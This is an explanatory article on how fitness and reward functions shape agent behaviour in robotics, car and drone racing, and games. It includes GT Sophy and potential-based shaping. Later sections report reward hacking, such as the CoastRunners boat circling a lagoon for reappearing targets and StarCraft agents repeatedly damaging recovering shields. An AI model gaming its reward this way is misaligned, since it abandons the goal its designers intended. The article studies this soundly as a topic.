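# Fitness functions for agent behaviour in races and social tasks

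## What a fitness function is and how an optimiser uses it

A fitness function assigns a numerical score to an agent's behaviour, which an optimiser uses to compare agents. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Roboticists usually call the policy a controller, and it is often a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. An optimiser repeatedly changes the policy to raise the score.

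The method suits problems where designers know what they want done but not how to do it. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008), a survey of two decades of experiments, describes this as the normal situation with autonomous robots.

The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to achieve, but the optimiser uses only the fitness score. When nobody can measure the goal directly, the score comes from a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For a robot that should find its way to a lamp, a natural proxy is its distance from the lamp at the end of a trial. This works well in an empty room, but it can mislead when there are walls, since a robot may stop a few centimetres from the lamp on the wrong side of a wall. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the proxy in a way that fails the intended goal. Goodhart's law is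 the broader observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target.

### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of policies and breeds new ones from the best. Floreano and Urzelai's *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* describes a small experiment with a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about five centimetres across. A lamp, normally off, hung at one end of the arena, and there was a black patch of floor at the other. The robot had to drive over the black patch to switch on the lamp, then go to a grey patch beneath the lamp and stay there.

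The population consisted of 100 strings of bits, each encoding one neural network. To score a string, the experimenters ran its network on the robot from a random starting position for 500 cycles of 0.1 seconds each. Fitness was the fraction of cycles the robot spent on the grey patch with the lamp on. A robot that waited under the unlit lamp scored zero, as did one that lit the lamp and never came back. No robot could score 1, because the trip to the switch took time.

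The optimiser then made five copies of each of the 20 highest-scoring strings, giving a new population of 100, and discarded the other 80 (selection). Pairs of strings in the new population exchanged segments with probability 0.2 (crossover), and each bit had a 0.05 chance of changing (mutation), which changed about three bits per string in the more compact, 60-bit encoding. The new population then went through the same test. The best robots eventually scored about 0.6 when the strings encoded rules for adjusting the network's connections during the trial, and about 0.5 when the strings fixed the connection strengths in advance.

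The algorithm used the score only to sort the strings. The score reduced fifty seconds of driving to one number, which didn't show which turn had been a mistake. Under this kind of selection, the size of a lead makes no difference. The twentieth string is copied five times and the twenty-first is not copied at all, however close their scores are. Other schemes take the size of the lead into account. In *An Empirical Study for Fitness Function Selection in Fuzzy Logic Controllers*, Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis picked parents with a simulated roulette wheel that had wider slots for fitter controllers.

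This process takes many trials. In one experiment that Nelson and colleagues review, testing 50 generations of 75 controllers on a service robot took about 200 hours. Many researchers therefore evolve controllers in simulation and test only the best ones on hardware.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning improves an agent while it acts. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and uses its policy to choose an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. The learning rule uses the reward to update the policy, so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely in similar situations.

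The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount rate, which lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward on the tenth step counts about 39% as much as the same reward on the first.

Seemingly small choices in the reward change what the agent learns. If a robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and 0 at every other step, with no discounting, an escape after 5,000 steps earns the same return as one after 50, so the reward doesn't favour speed. If the robot instead gets −1 for every step spent inside, the 5,000-step escape returns −5,000 and the 50-step escape returns −50.

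Many algorithms also learn a value function, an estimate of the future return from each state. A program learning noughts and crosses can start by guessing that its chance of winning from any unfinished position is 0.5. After a move, it shifts the estimate for the earlier position a small fraction of the way towards the estimate for the later one. Over many games, these updates carry the final results back to the estimates for the positions that led to them. An evolutionary algorithm does not distinguish between positions in this way, so if a policy wins, every move in the game gets equal credit.

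The two kinds of optimiser can still use the same score. Nelson and colleagues write most of the functions in their survey as a momentary value f, which they average over the time steps of a trial to get the total fitness F. A reinforcement learner could use the same f as its reward.

### How much of the solution the score contains

A designer can build a great deal of knowledge of how to solve the task into a fitness function, or almost none. Nelson and colleagues sort the functions in their survey into seven classes by how much of this knowledge they contain, because a robot has learned more for itself when the function contained less of it.

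Training data fitness functions contain the most prior knowledge of the solution. A person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the sensor readings and the commands, and a controller's fitness is how closely it reproduces that record. The designers must therefore already have examples of a solution. In "clicker" training, a similar method, a person watches the robot and marks its attempts as good or bad. The trainer has to know how to do the task but need not be able to write a formula for it.

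Behavioural fitness functions score how the robot acts. Floreano and Mondada evolved a Khepera in 1996 to drive round a small maze without touching the walls, and used

f = ½(l + r) × (1 − √|l − r|) × (1 − s)

where l and r are the speeds of the left and right wheels and s is the strongest reading from the proximity sensors. The three factors favour driving fast, driving straight and keeping clear of walls. With all quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, a robot that runs both wheels at 0.8 with a sensor reading of 0.1 scores 0.72. One that turns on the spot, with one wheel at 0.8 and the other still, scores about 0.04. No term measures progress round the maze. The designers expected progress to follow from this style of driving, and by the fiftieth generation the best controller could circulate indefinitely without a collision.

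In functional incremental evolution, the designers change the fitness formula as the robots improve, so they specify intermediate steps as well as describing the solution. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, at the University of Sussex, wanted a camera on an overhead gantry to approach a triangle on a wall and avoid a rectangle. They first scored distance from the opposite wall, then closeness to a single target, and finally closeness to the triangle together with distance from the rectangle. Each stage took 20 generations.

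Tailored functions measure how much of the task the robot has completed, and often how it behaves as well. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues evolved a Khepera robot to push a box towards a light. Their simplest function was the distance the box had moved minus half the final distance between the box and the robot. They compared it with three others, two of which used sensor readings or wheel speeds. The simplest function specified the least about how to push and produced the best results, but Nelson and colleagues consider the comparison too weak statistically to generalise from.

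Another option, environmental incremental evolution, keeps the fitness function fixed and makes the environment harder in stages. Nakamura's simulated robot had to find a peg, pick it up and drop it outside an arena, and its fitness was the time left when it finished. At first, the robot started each trial with the peg already in its gripper. Later the peg lay directly in front of it, and in the last stage the robot started from a random position. Nolfi had earlier evolved almost the same behaviour with a scoring procedure so detailed that only one overall strategy could emerge. His robots succeeded in over 90% of attempts, both in simulation and on hardware.

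In competitive selection, the difficulty of the task depends on the opponent. Nolfi and Floreano scored a prey robot by t/T and a predator robot by 1 − t/T, where t is the time of contact and T is the length of the trial. Both populations became competent within about 25 generations and then cycled between better and worse performance. Because such a score is relative, a prey robot that survives half the trial may be a fast one facing good predators or a slow one facing poor ones.

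Aggregate fitness functions give the optimiser the least guidance on how to do a task, because they score only the result. Earon and colleagues put a six-legged robot on a treadmill and used F = d, where d is the distance it walked. A population of 30 produced working gaits after 23 generations. Gomi and Ide, by contrast, had scored a legged robot on its leg strokes, motor currents, tilt and belly scraping against the floor.

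The order shows how much the designers supplied, but it is weak evidence of which functions work best. Nearly every study in the survey reports success, and Nelson and colleagues remark that most failures will have gone unpublished. A function's class also depends on how one states the task. Distance travelled is an aggregate score when the task is to cover ground, but at most a partial sign of success when the task is to deliver a parcel.

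### The bootstrap problem

Designers do not always score the result alone, because doing so can leave the search unable to get started. This is called the bootstrap problem. For example, a robot might have to collect scattered objects and bring them to a nest, with fitness equal to the number of objects there at the end. A random controller cannot navigate, recognise an object or find the nest, so it is very unlikely to deliver even one. Every member of the first generation scores zero, so selection cannot favour any of them and the population drifts.

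*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) distinguishes the problem of scores that don't differ from deception, in which scores differ but lead the search the wrong way. For example, if a lamp is behind a dead end, a robot must first move away from the lamp to reach it, but a score for closeness penalises that move. Adding more partial credit for closeness makes the deception worse. One response is to select for behaviour unlike anything seen before and use the performance score only to recognise a solution. The review *Evolutionary robotics* lists repeated experiments in which this worked better than selecting for performance.

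Nelson and colleagues name three remedies for the bootstrap problem: starting in easy surroundings, starting against weak opponents, and using a temporary score that the real one later replaces. Nelson and Grant combined the last two in a game where teams of robots searched a maze for each other's home marker. A controller earned 1.5 points for a win and lost 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a defeat. As long as no controller in the population could win a game, the program instead scored them on distance travelled, with penalties for getting stuck. Shaping means adding intermediate rewards so that an agent gets feedback before it can finish the task. *Beyond black-box optimization*, another review of the field, distinguishes a "process helper", which assists the search, from a "goal refiner", which changes what counts as a good solution. A distance score that is dropped after the first win is a process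 helper, but it would become part of the goal if it were kept permanently.

Language model training stalls for the same reason. A common method samples a group of answers to one question and makes the better-scoring answers more likely. If every answer fails, the scores are the same and the model has nothing to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) records a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model and every attempt failed.

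Shaping does not always help when rewards are sparse. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten nodes each. It never succeeded, and three methods that should have helped with sparse rewards failed too. Two of them gave credit for intermediate steps, but they estimated a step's value by how often attempts continuing from it reached the right answer, which never happened. Using a stronger model to make the estimates produced some credit, but the small model still did not learn. Mixing in graphs with five arms of five nodes worked. Graphs with only two arms did not help, because the model learned to check two branches and stop.

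*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports more success with partial credit on programming tasks. Training first on the share of tests passed made it possible to then train on full success. This probably worked because a program can pass some tests before it passes all of them, whereas the step credit in the graph task depended on reaching the complete answer.

### Three axes for comparing scores

Floreano and Urzelai propose a second way to describe fitness functions, which they call fitness space. It has three axes.

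The functional–behavioural axis separates scores for the mechanism from scores for its effects. One early walking robot earned fitness when the oscillations in its controller had the right frequency and amplitude, which is a functional measure. Distance covered is a behavioural measure on this axis, although Nelson and colleagues call it aggregate and use "behavioural" for measures of how a robot acts. A functional score gives the closest match to the design the robot's makers had in mind, but it would miss a worn wheel that pulls the robot to one side. A behavioural score takes such defects into account, but the robot may crawl when its makers wanted it to walk.

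The external–internal axis concerns whether the agent can take the measurement itself. A robot can read its own battery level, but measuring its exact distance from an obstacle may require an overhead camera, so a score that uses that distance limits the robot to the laboratory. The explicit–implicit axis concerns how many constraints the designers impose. Simulated creatures that reproduce whenever their energy passes a threshold have an implicit fitness function. Awarding separate points for food gathered, distance from predators and recognition of their own kind would make it explicit, and the designers would then have to decide how to weight each item.

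Floreano and Urzelai illustrate the trade-off with two imaginary scores for a legged robot. The first gives points for following a prescribed leg rhythm and for the distance the robot covers with its belly off the ground. It should produce an efficient gait, but the search is harder and measuring the distance requires extra equipment. The second gives points only for running the motors and keeping the belly raised. It needs no outside equipment, but it may well produce robots that move their legs and stay in place.

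### Races and conversations

A race looks easy to score because it has the two features that Nelson and colleagues associate with aggregate fitness: a definite point of completion, when the car crosses the line, and a final quantity, its time. Competitors and spectators agree beforehand that the lower time wins. Scoring by time doesn't require a theory of good driving, and a beginner that cannot yet finish a lap can get partial credit for its distance along the track. The time doesn't account for contact or cutting corners, but officials can usually write down rules for these.

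A conversation has no finishing line. It ends when someone leaves, whether satisfied or fed up, so its length alone doesn't show how well it went. The people in it may want different things, such as comfort, information or a changed mind. Much of the result is in another person's thoughts, which the agent's sensors can't measure, and some of it appears only weeks later, when advice turns out well or badly. Designers can ask a person to judge, as in clicker training, or they can measure something that tends to accompany a good conversation, such as a rating, a return visit or a pattern of brain activity. Each of these measures is a proxy, and someone has to show that it tracks the goal. Most of that work is already done for a lap time, because the parties accepted speed as the goal when they agreed to race.

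## Lap time in Gran Turismo and drone racing

A lap time measures speed exactly, but a driver gets it only once per lap. A program that makes ten decisions a second makes about 1,140 of them in a lap of 114 seconds, and the time doesn't show which ones were good. Engineers at Sony AI faced this problem when they built GT Sophy, a program that learned to drive in the PlayStation 4 racing simulation Gran Turismo Sport. As Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, the team rewarded distance at every step and left lap time out of the reward. They used lap time afterwards as one of the measures for choosing among saved policies.

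### Metres instead of seconds

For a car alone on the track, the reward has four terms. (Races against other cars add collision penalties and a passing bonus.) The main one is progress:

R = l′ − l

Here l is the car's distance in metres along the centre line of the track, and l′ is its distance a tenth of a second later. A car moving along the centre line at 50 metres per second earns 5 points per step.

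To find l, the program takes the point on the centre line nearest to the car, which favours short lines through corners. On a half-circle whose centre line has a radius of 50 metres, a car that stays 5 metres inside the centre line drives 141 metres and gets credit for 157. According to Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022), the designers therefore did not have to specify a racing line or braking points, which would have been difficult to engineer in such a complex simulation.

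The same arithmetic would pay a car to cut across the grass. Wurman and colleagues withheld the progress reward while the car was off course, which in the game means that three or more tyres are out of bounds. They also added a penalty:

R = −t × v²

where t is the time the car spent off course during the step and v is its speed in kilometres per hour. Withholding progress might not have been enough by itself. Suppose a slow series of bends takes 8 seconds at 20 metres per second and earns 160 points. A car that cuts straight across in 2 seconds at 60 metres per second earns nothing on the grass, but it then has 6 seconds on the next straight, where it earns 360.

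The wall penalty has the same form, with t as the time in contact with a wall. It helps the agent learn to avoid walls. Because the speed is squared, the penalty is four times as large at 200 km/h as at 100 km/h.

The last term penalises tyre slip, because a sliding car is harder to control. For each tyre, the program multiplies the amount of slip, capped at 1, by the angle between the slip's direction and the direction the tyre points. It then subtracts the sum of the four results from the reward. Sony AI describes this term as an extra signal to speed up learning, but it stayed in the reward throughout training, so it could also have discouraged faster lines that involved more sliding.

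The team multiplied each term by a weight, which they tuned by hand for each track. They also changed the formulas for the Circuit de la Sarthe, the track of the 24 Hours of Le Mans. Cars there exceed 300 km/h, and squaring such speeds produced very large penalties, so the off-course penalty used speed rather than its square. The team doubled this penalty at the first and last chicanes, which are tight S-shaped bends. They also dropped the tyre-slip term for this track.

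### How a reward for distance favours speed

Every car that completes a lap covers the same length of centre line, so progress alone does not favour a fast lap over a slow one. The table compares two cars at constant speed on an imaginary 1,000-metre track.

| | Car at 50 m/s | Car at 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 20 s | 25 s |
| Steps per lap | 200 | 250 |
| Reward per step | 5 | 4 |
| Undiscounted total per lap | 1,000 | 1,000 |
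| Undiscounted total in 150 s | 7,500 | 6,000 |
| Discounted return with no time limit | 481 | 385 |

Speed matters when both cars have the same amount of time. GT Sophy's standard training runs lasted 150 seconds, in which the faster car would go 1,500 metres further. But the code that Wurman and colleagues published never marks a step as the end of the task, so the learning algorithm's estimates of future reward extended past the 150 seconds.

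Discounting made GT Sophy's return depend on its speed. The discount rate was 0.9896 per step, which gives a horizon of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9896), or about 96 steps (9.6 seconds). The return from a constant reward is that reward multiplied by the horizon, so 5 points per step gives about 481 and 4 points gives about 385. For a car at constant speed, the return equals the distance it covers in those 9.6 seconds.

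GT Sophy learned to maximise its progress over roughly the next ten seconds, with earlier progress counting for more. A reward ten seconds away counts 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 114 seconds away counts less than 0.001% as much.

With such a short horizon, an agent can reject a choice that would make the whole lap faster. Suppose that slowing down for a corner loses the car 3 metres over the next second and gains it 4 metres over the following eight seconds. The car ends up a metre ahead. But after discounting, the loss counts as 2.9 metres and the gain as 2.5, so the agent gets a higher return by not slowing down.

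### What happened when the team changed the reward

Wurman and colleagues ran an ablation, removing or replacing one component of the reward at a time to see what it contributed. They trained five agents with each version on the Lago Maggiore track and averaged the results. With the full reward, the lap time was 114.47 seconds and 98% of laps stayed within the course boundaries. Without the off-course penalty, the lap time rose to 115.07 seconds and only 90% of laps stayed within bounds.

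The penalty thus improved both speed and obedience to the rules, at least on this track. At Sarthe, by contrast, Sony AI shows an agent that, without an off-course penalty, learned to go faster by cutting corners. Under the game's rules, it would have received 28 seconds in penalties for that driving. The tracks may explain the difference, since Wurman and colleagues describe Sarthe's corners as particularly easy to cut.

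A third version of the reward used a fixed cost per step and did far worse, with an average lap time apparently over 130 seconds. The paper does not define this term, but judging by its name, it seems to be a constant deduction for every step, like the −1 used to encourage the robot in the maze to finish quickly.

That robot could stop the deductions by escaping, but if a car loses 1 point per step in a task that never ends, its discounted return is about −96 whether it drives well or stands still. Ending the deductions at the finish line would hardly have helped, because at the start of a 114-second lap, finishing one second sooner would change the discounted return by about 0.00007 points. Under the progress reward, going 1% faster raises the return by 1%, and the difference appears in the reward at the next step.

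This probably explains why the fixed cost did so badly, even though it matches the goal of a race better than distance along a centre line does. A less severe discount would give the finish more weight, but the bootstrap problem would remain.

### Time trials against human drivers

In July 2021, three leading Gran Turismo drivers each had half an hour to beat GT Sophy's time on one track. They could see a "ghost" of its car, which showed its line and speed but could not touch theirs.

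| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap | GT Sophy's lap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s | 1.547 s |
| Lago Maggiore GP | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s | 0.217 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s | 1.808 s |

Gallo came closest, and on his 26th attempt he was ahead for the first half of the lap. He later improved to 114.181 seconds, which was faster than GT Sophy's lap in the trial. Sony AI reports that over 200 laps of the same track, GT Sophy had a best time of 114.071 seconds and a mean of 114.208. Its main advantage on this track was that it could consistently repeat a time that the best human had reached once.

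It also had better information than the drivers, with exact coordinates for the track edges and exact readings of the load on each tyre. It responded within about 30 milliseconds, whereas a common figure for professional athletes is 200 to 250. To test whether reaction speed explained the result, Wurman and colleagues retrained it on Maggiore with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. All three versions still beat the best human time.

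Most of GT Sophy's training went into cutting the last few tenths of a second from its lap times. It could get round a track within a few hours and was faster than 95% of human players within a day or two, but it took at least nine more days to reach its final lap times. The same approach worked on the 20.8-kilometre Nürburgring Nordschleife, where GT Sophy lapped in 5 minutes 22.975 seconds, compared with the best human time of 5 minutes 26.682 seconds.

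GT Sophy has since become part of a commercial game. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) traces its development from a release on four circuits in 2023 to version 3.0 in December 2025, when the program could drive well over 500 cars. It also describes a 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues in which language models wrote the reward code from a short description of the goal. Agents trained with that code were competitive with GT Sophy, whose reward people had spent years designing.

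### Distance to the next gate

A racing drone has to fly through a series of square gates in a set order, with no road to follow between them. The pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Designers usually measure the drone's progress by how much closer it gets to the next gate.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used this measure to train Swift, a drone that raced three human champions. Its reward at each step was

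r = progress + camera + smoothness − crash

The progress term is a weight times the reduction in distance to the centre of the next gate. Moving 10 metres closer to the gate earns the same undiscounted total at any speed, just as a lap does in Gran Turismo, and a drone that backs away from a gate and returns gains nothing. The theory of shaping uses this property.

The camera term rewards the drone for pointing its camera at the next gate. A drone that can see the gate can estimate its own position more accurately, so the term helps it fly fast even though the term does not measure speed. The term did not force Swift to keep the gate always in view. Kaufmann and colleagues found that human pilots turned towards the next gate earlier than Swift did, and they suggest Swift had learned to rely on other cues during some manoeuvres.

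The smoothness term discourages fast rotation and abrupt changes in commands. The crash term subtracts 5 points if the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted space, and the training episode then ends.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against the champions and set the fastest race time by half a second. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. The reward did not depend on the opponent, so Swift flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of a crash.

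### A better objective or a better optimiser

Before reinforcement learning took over, the usual approach to fast drone flight was to plan a route and then follow it. In trajectory tracking, a computer spends hours calculating the fastest flight through the gates, using a mathematical model of the drone. During the flight, a controller tries to minimise the difference between the drone's actual and planned states at each moment. Contouring control rewards progress along a planned path and penalises distance from it, but does not fix the timing in advance.

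*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared both methods with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy's reward was gate progress minus a small penalty for rotation, with 10 points for finishing and −10 for a collision. All three methods used the same simple model of the drone for planning or training. The researchers tested them in that model, in a more realistic simulation and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

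| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | no finish, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no finish, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was fastest in the simple model. A time-optimal plan always uses all the available motor power, leaving none to correct errors. When the real drone falls behind, the controller steers it toward a point it should already have passed, which can make it crash into a gate. Earlier researchers had made tracking reliable on a real drone by planning for less thrust than the motors could deliver, but this raised the lap time to 6.12 seconds.

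Song and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether reinforcement learning won because it is a better optimiser or because it had a better objective. In the first, they compared reinforcement learning trained on the tracking objective with the conventional controller. Reinforcement learning followed the plan less closely, and both methods failed in the realistic simulation. In the second, they trained the same reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each objective. In the realistic simulation, the policy trained on gate progress passed every gate, while the one trained on tracking failed. They conclude that reinforcement learning won because it "optimizes a better objective".

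The experiments support this conclusion for one kind of vehicle, but they do not fully separate the two explanations. Conventional control methods cannot optimise gate progress because it lacks the mathematical structure they need, so the researchers could not test a conventional controller with the better objective. Part of the benefit of reinforcement learning is that it can optimise such an objective.

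Gate progress, like the other two objectives, is a proxy for lap time. It remains useful even when the drone is somewhere its designers didn't expect, because there is always a next gate to approach. A planned trajectory quickly loses its value once the drone has left it.

### Races in 2025 and 2026

Swift flew on a track where its designers had collected flight data with an external motion-capture system. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League prohibited such aids in its April 2025 competition and allowed each drone a single forward-facing camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system from Delft University of Technology that won the knockout tournament between humans and AI. The system beat three human world champions in succession. Its fastest time for two laps of eleven gates was 16.56 seconds, and the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds.

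The Delft team trained several networks with different rewards and different amounts of random variation in the simulated drone. They named each network after its best time, so M16's best time was just over 16 seconds. Faster networks tended to be less reliable. M23 completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, while M17, which won the individual time trial, completed five out of seven. M17 crashed twice because hard manoeuvres exceeded the range of the drone's acceleration sensor, and the team corrected for this during the competition.

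M16 was a retrained version of M17. The published settings appear to show that the retraining gave no weight to progress and tripled the weight on the gates. If so, the progress reward was a temporary aid, like the distance score that Nelson and Grant dropped once their maze robots could win a game.

A MonoRace network's score in simulation predicted its real lap times well but its crashes poorly. In simulation, every network succeeded in about 90% of attempts. In Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, Guido de Croon, one of the system's designers, explains that the training took place in a stripped-down physics simulator without simulated vision. The network received an estimate of the drone's position. In a real flight that estimate can be wrong, which caused some of the crashes.

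MonoRace also came only third in a race between four autonomous drones. It was more than twice as fast as the slowest, but it could not detect other drones and flew into one while lapping it.

At the next championship, in January 2026, the Korean pilot MinChan Kim beat the fastest autonomous drone, TII Racing's, in a best-of-nine final between human and AI. The organisers' announcement, Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), gives TII Racing's best lap as 12.032 seconds. The Delft team was second with 12.832 seconds and won the main race between several drones.

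Khaleej Times' Arabic report *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* describes how Kim often let the drone take an early lead and concentrated on flying cleanly through the gates. With the score at four wins each, the drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher with the losing team, said that Kim's advantage was that he could keep flying after a fall. Kaufmann and colleagues had reported the same weakness in Swift, which was not trained to continue after a crash.

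## Points for targets in the boat race CoastRunners

GT Sophy's designers wrote a reward for driving along the track. In 2016, researchers at the AI company OpenAI tried an easier method: they trained an agent on the racing game CoastRunners and used the game's own score as the reward.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, says most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players score points by hitting targets along the route and get none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems raced.

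The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that the targets had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20% higher than human players' scores, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

This is a case of reward hacking. The optimiser worked as it should, but the assumption that a high score meant racing well was wrong. It held for human players because they already wanted to finish the race.

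### How a loop outscores a course

OpenAI did not publish the game's point values, so the numbers here are made up. Suppose every target is worth 100 points, an attempt lasts 200 seconds, and a boat stops scoring once it crosses the finishing line.

| | Finishing the course | Circling in the lagoon |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 50, each hit once | 3, reappearing |
| Time needed | 100 s | 10 s per circle |
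| Points per second | 50 | 30 |
| Total after 100 s | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Total after 200 s | 5,000 | 6,000 |

A boat circling in the lagoon scores fewer points per second than one racing the course, but the points there never run out. The circling boat overtakes the finisher after 167 seconds and is 20% ahead at the end of a 200-second attempt. A 2,000-point bonus for finishing would let the finisher win that attempt, but in a 300-second attempt the circling boat would win again, by 9,000 points to 7,000.

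With these numbers, discounting can also make the return from the course higher than the return from the lagoon, if the agent's horizon is shorter than about 110 seconds. Even then, the agent might get a higher return by turning back just before the finish line, because it can't score any more points after crossing it.

The loop depends on the targets reappearing. If each target counted only once, the lagoon would be worth 300 points in all. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that designers have to examine the reward and the environment together. They think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon.

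A similar loop occurred in the strategy game StarCraft II. In one test, teams of agents earned rewards for damaging enemy units or their shields. One type of enemy has shields that recover over time, so instead of destroying these units, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Points along the route are a common form of shaping, and researchers had encountered this problem long before CoastRunners. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of the first experiments. The agent earned a reward when it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved away, so it kept circling the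 starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

A bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 50 metres gets about 100 metres closer to a distant goal on one half of the circle and about 100 metres further away on the other. If every metre closer earned one point and moving away lost none, ten circles would earn about as much as riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away.

Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions. An agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every other move, so it loses 2 points by stepping forward and then back. If the designer adds 3 points for each step forward, the same two steps earn 1 point, and an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than it would get from the goal.

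The obvious fix is to subtract 3 points for each step back. A step forward followed by a step back then loses the agent 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward, the base reward, plus a shaping term:

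F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. They proved that whatever potential the designer chooses, the policies that are best with the shaping term are exactly those that were best without it.

Adding up the shaping terms shows why. Over three steps, starting in state s₀, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel. As long as the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on where the agent started, so shaping changes the return of every policy from that state equally, and a policy that was nearly the best also remains nearly the best.

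Without discounting, γ is 1. If the agent travels from A to B to C and back to A, the shaping terms add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Shaping therefore adds no net reward for completing a closed loop, whatever its length. In this case, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state where rewards stop.

If the agent discounts future rewards, leaving γ out of the formula lets it gain from looping again. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent steps from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back again. A plain difference gives 3 points and takes away 3 points one step later, which count as 2.7 after discounting, so each round trip gains 0.3. The correct formula gives 2.7 points and then takes away 3, which also count as 2.7, so the gain is zero.

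Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping term is safe in general. A different bonus may do no harm in a particular task, but a designer cannot rule out that it will make a worse policy earn the most reward without knowing more about the task.

A good potential estimates the reward the agent can still expect from each state. In one test described by Klassen, an agent had to cross a grid on which a move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, and it lost 1 point for each step. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly what the agent would lose on the rest of the journey. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding the shaping term has the same effect as starting the agent with the potential as its first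 estimate of future reward, which influences where it explores first.

How much the hint helps depends on the task. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), found that it sped up a humanoid robot's learning only slightly. Its main benefit was making the reward easier to tune, because the results depended less on how heavily the designers weighted the shaping terms.

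### Why the theorem would not have saved the boat

DeepMind (2020) used CoastRunners as an example of reward shaping that changes the best policy because it is not based on a potential. This description fits if the base reward is for finishing the race and the points for targets are added to it. But in OpenAI's experiment, the score was the whole reward. Turning the points for targets into a potential-based term would have left no base reward and made every policy equally good.

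The shaping covered by the theorem preserves the base reward's ranking of policies, including any mistakes in that ranking. The researchers would still have had to write a base reward for finishing quickly, and shaping could then have helped the agent learn to reach the finish line.

### The remedies OpenAI proposed

Clark and Amodei suggested three lines of research in addition to designing reward functions more carefully. The first was learning from demonstrations, in which the agent imitates people instead of maximising a score. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the course, so an agent that imitated them would too. But an agent trained only to imitate isn't rewarded for going faster than the people it copies, even though the aim of a race is usually to go faster than others.

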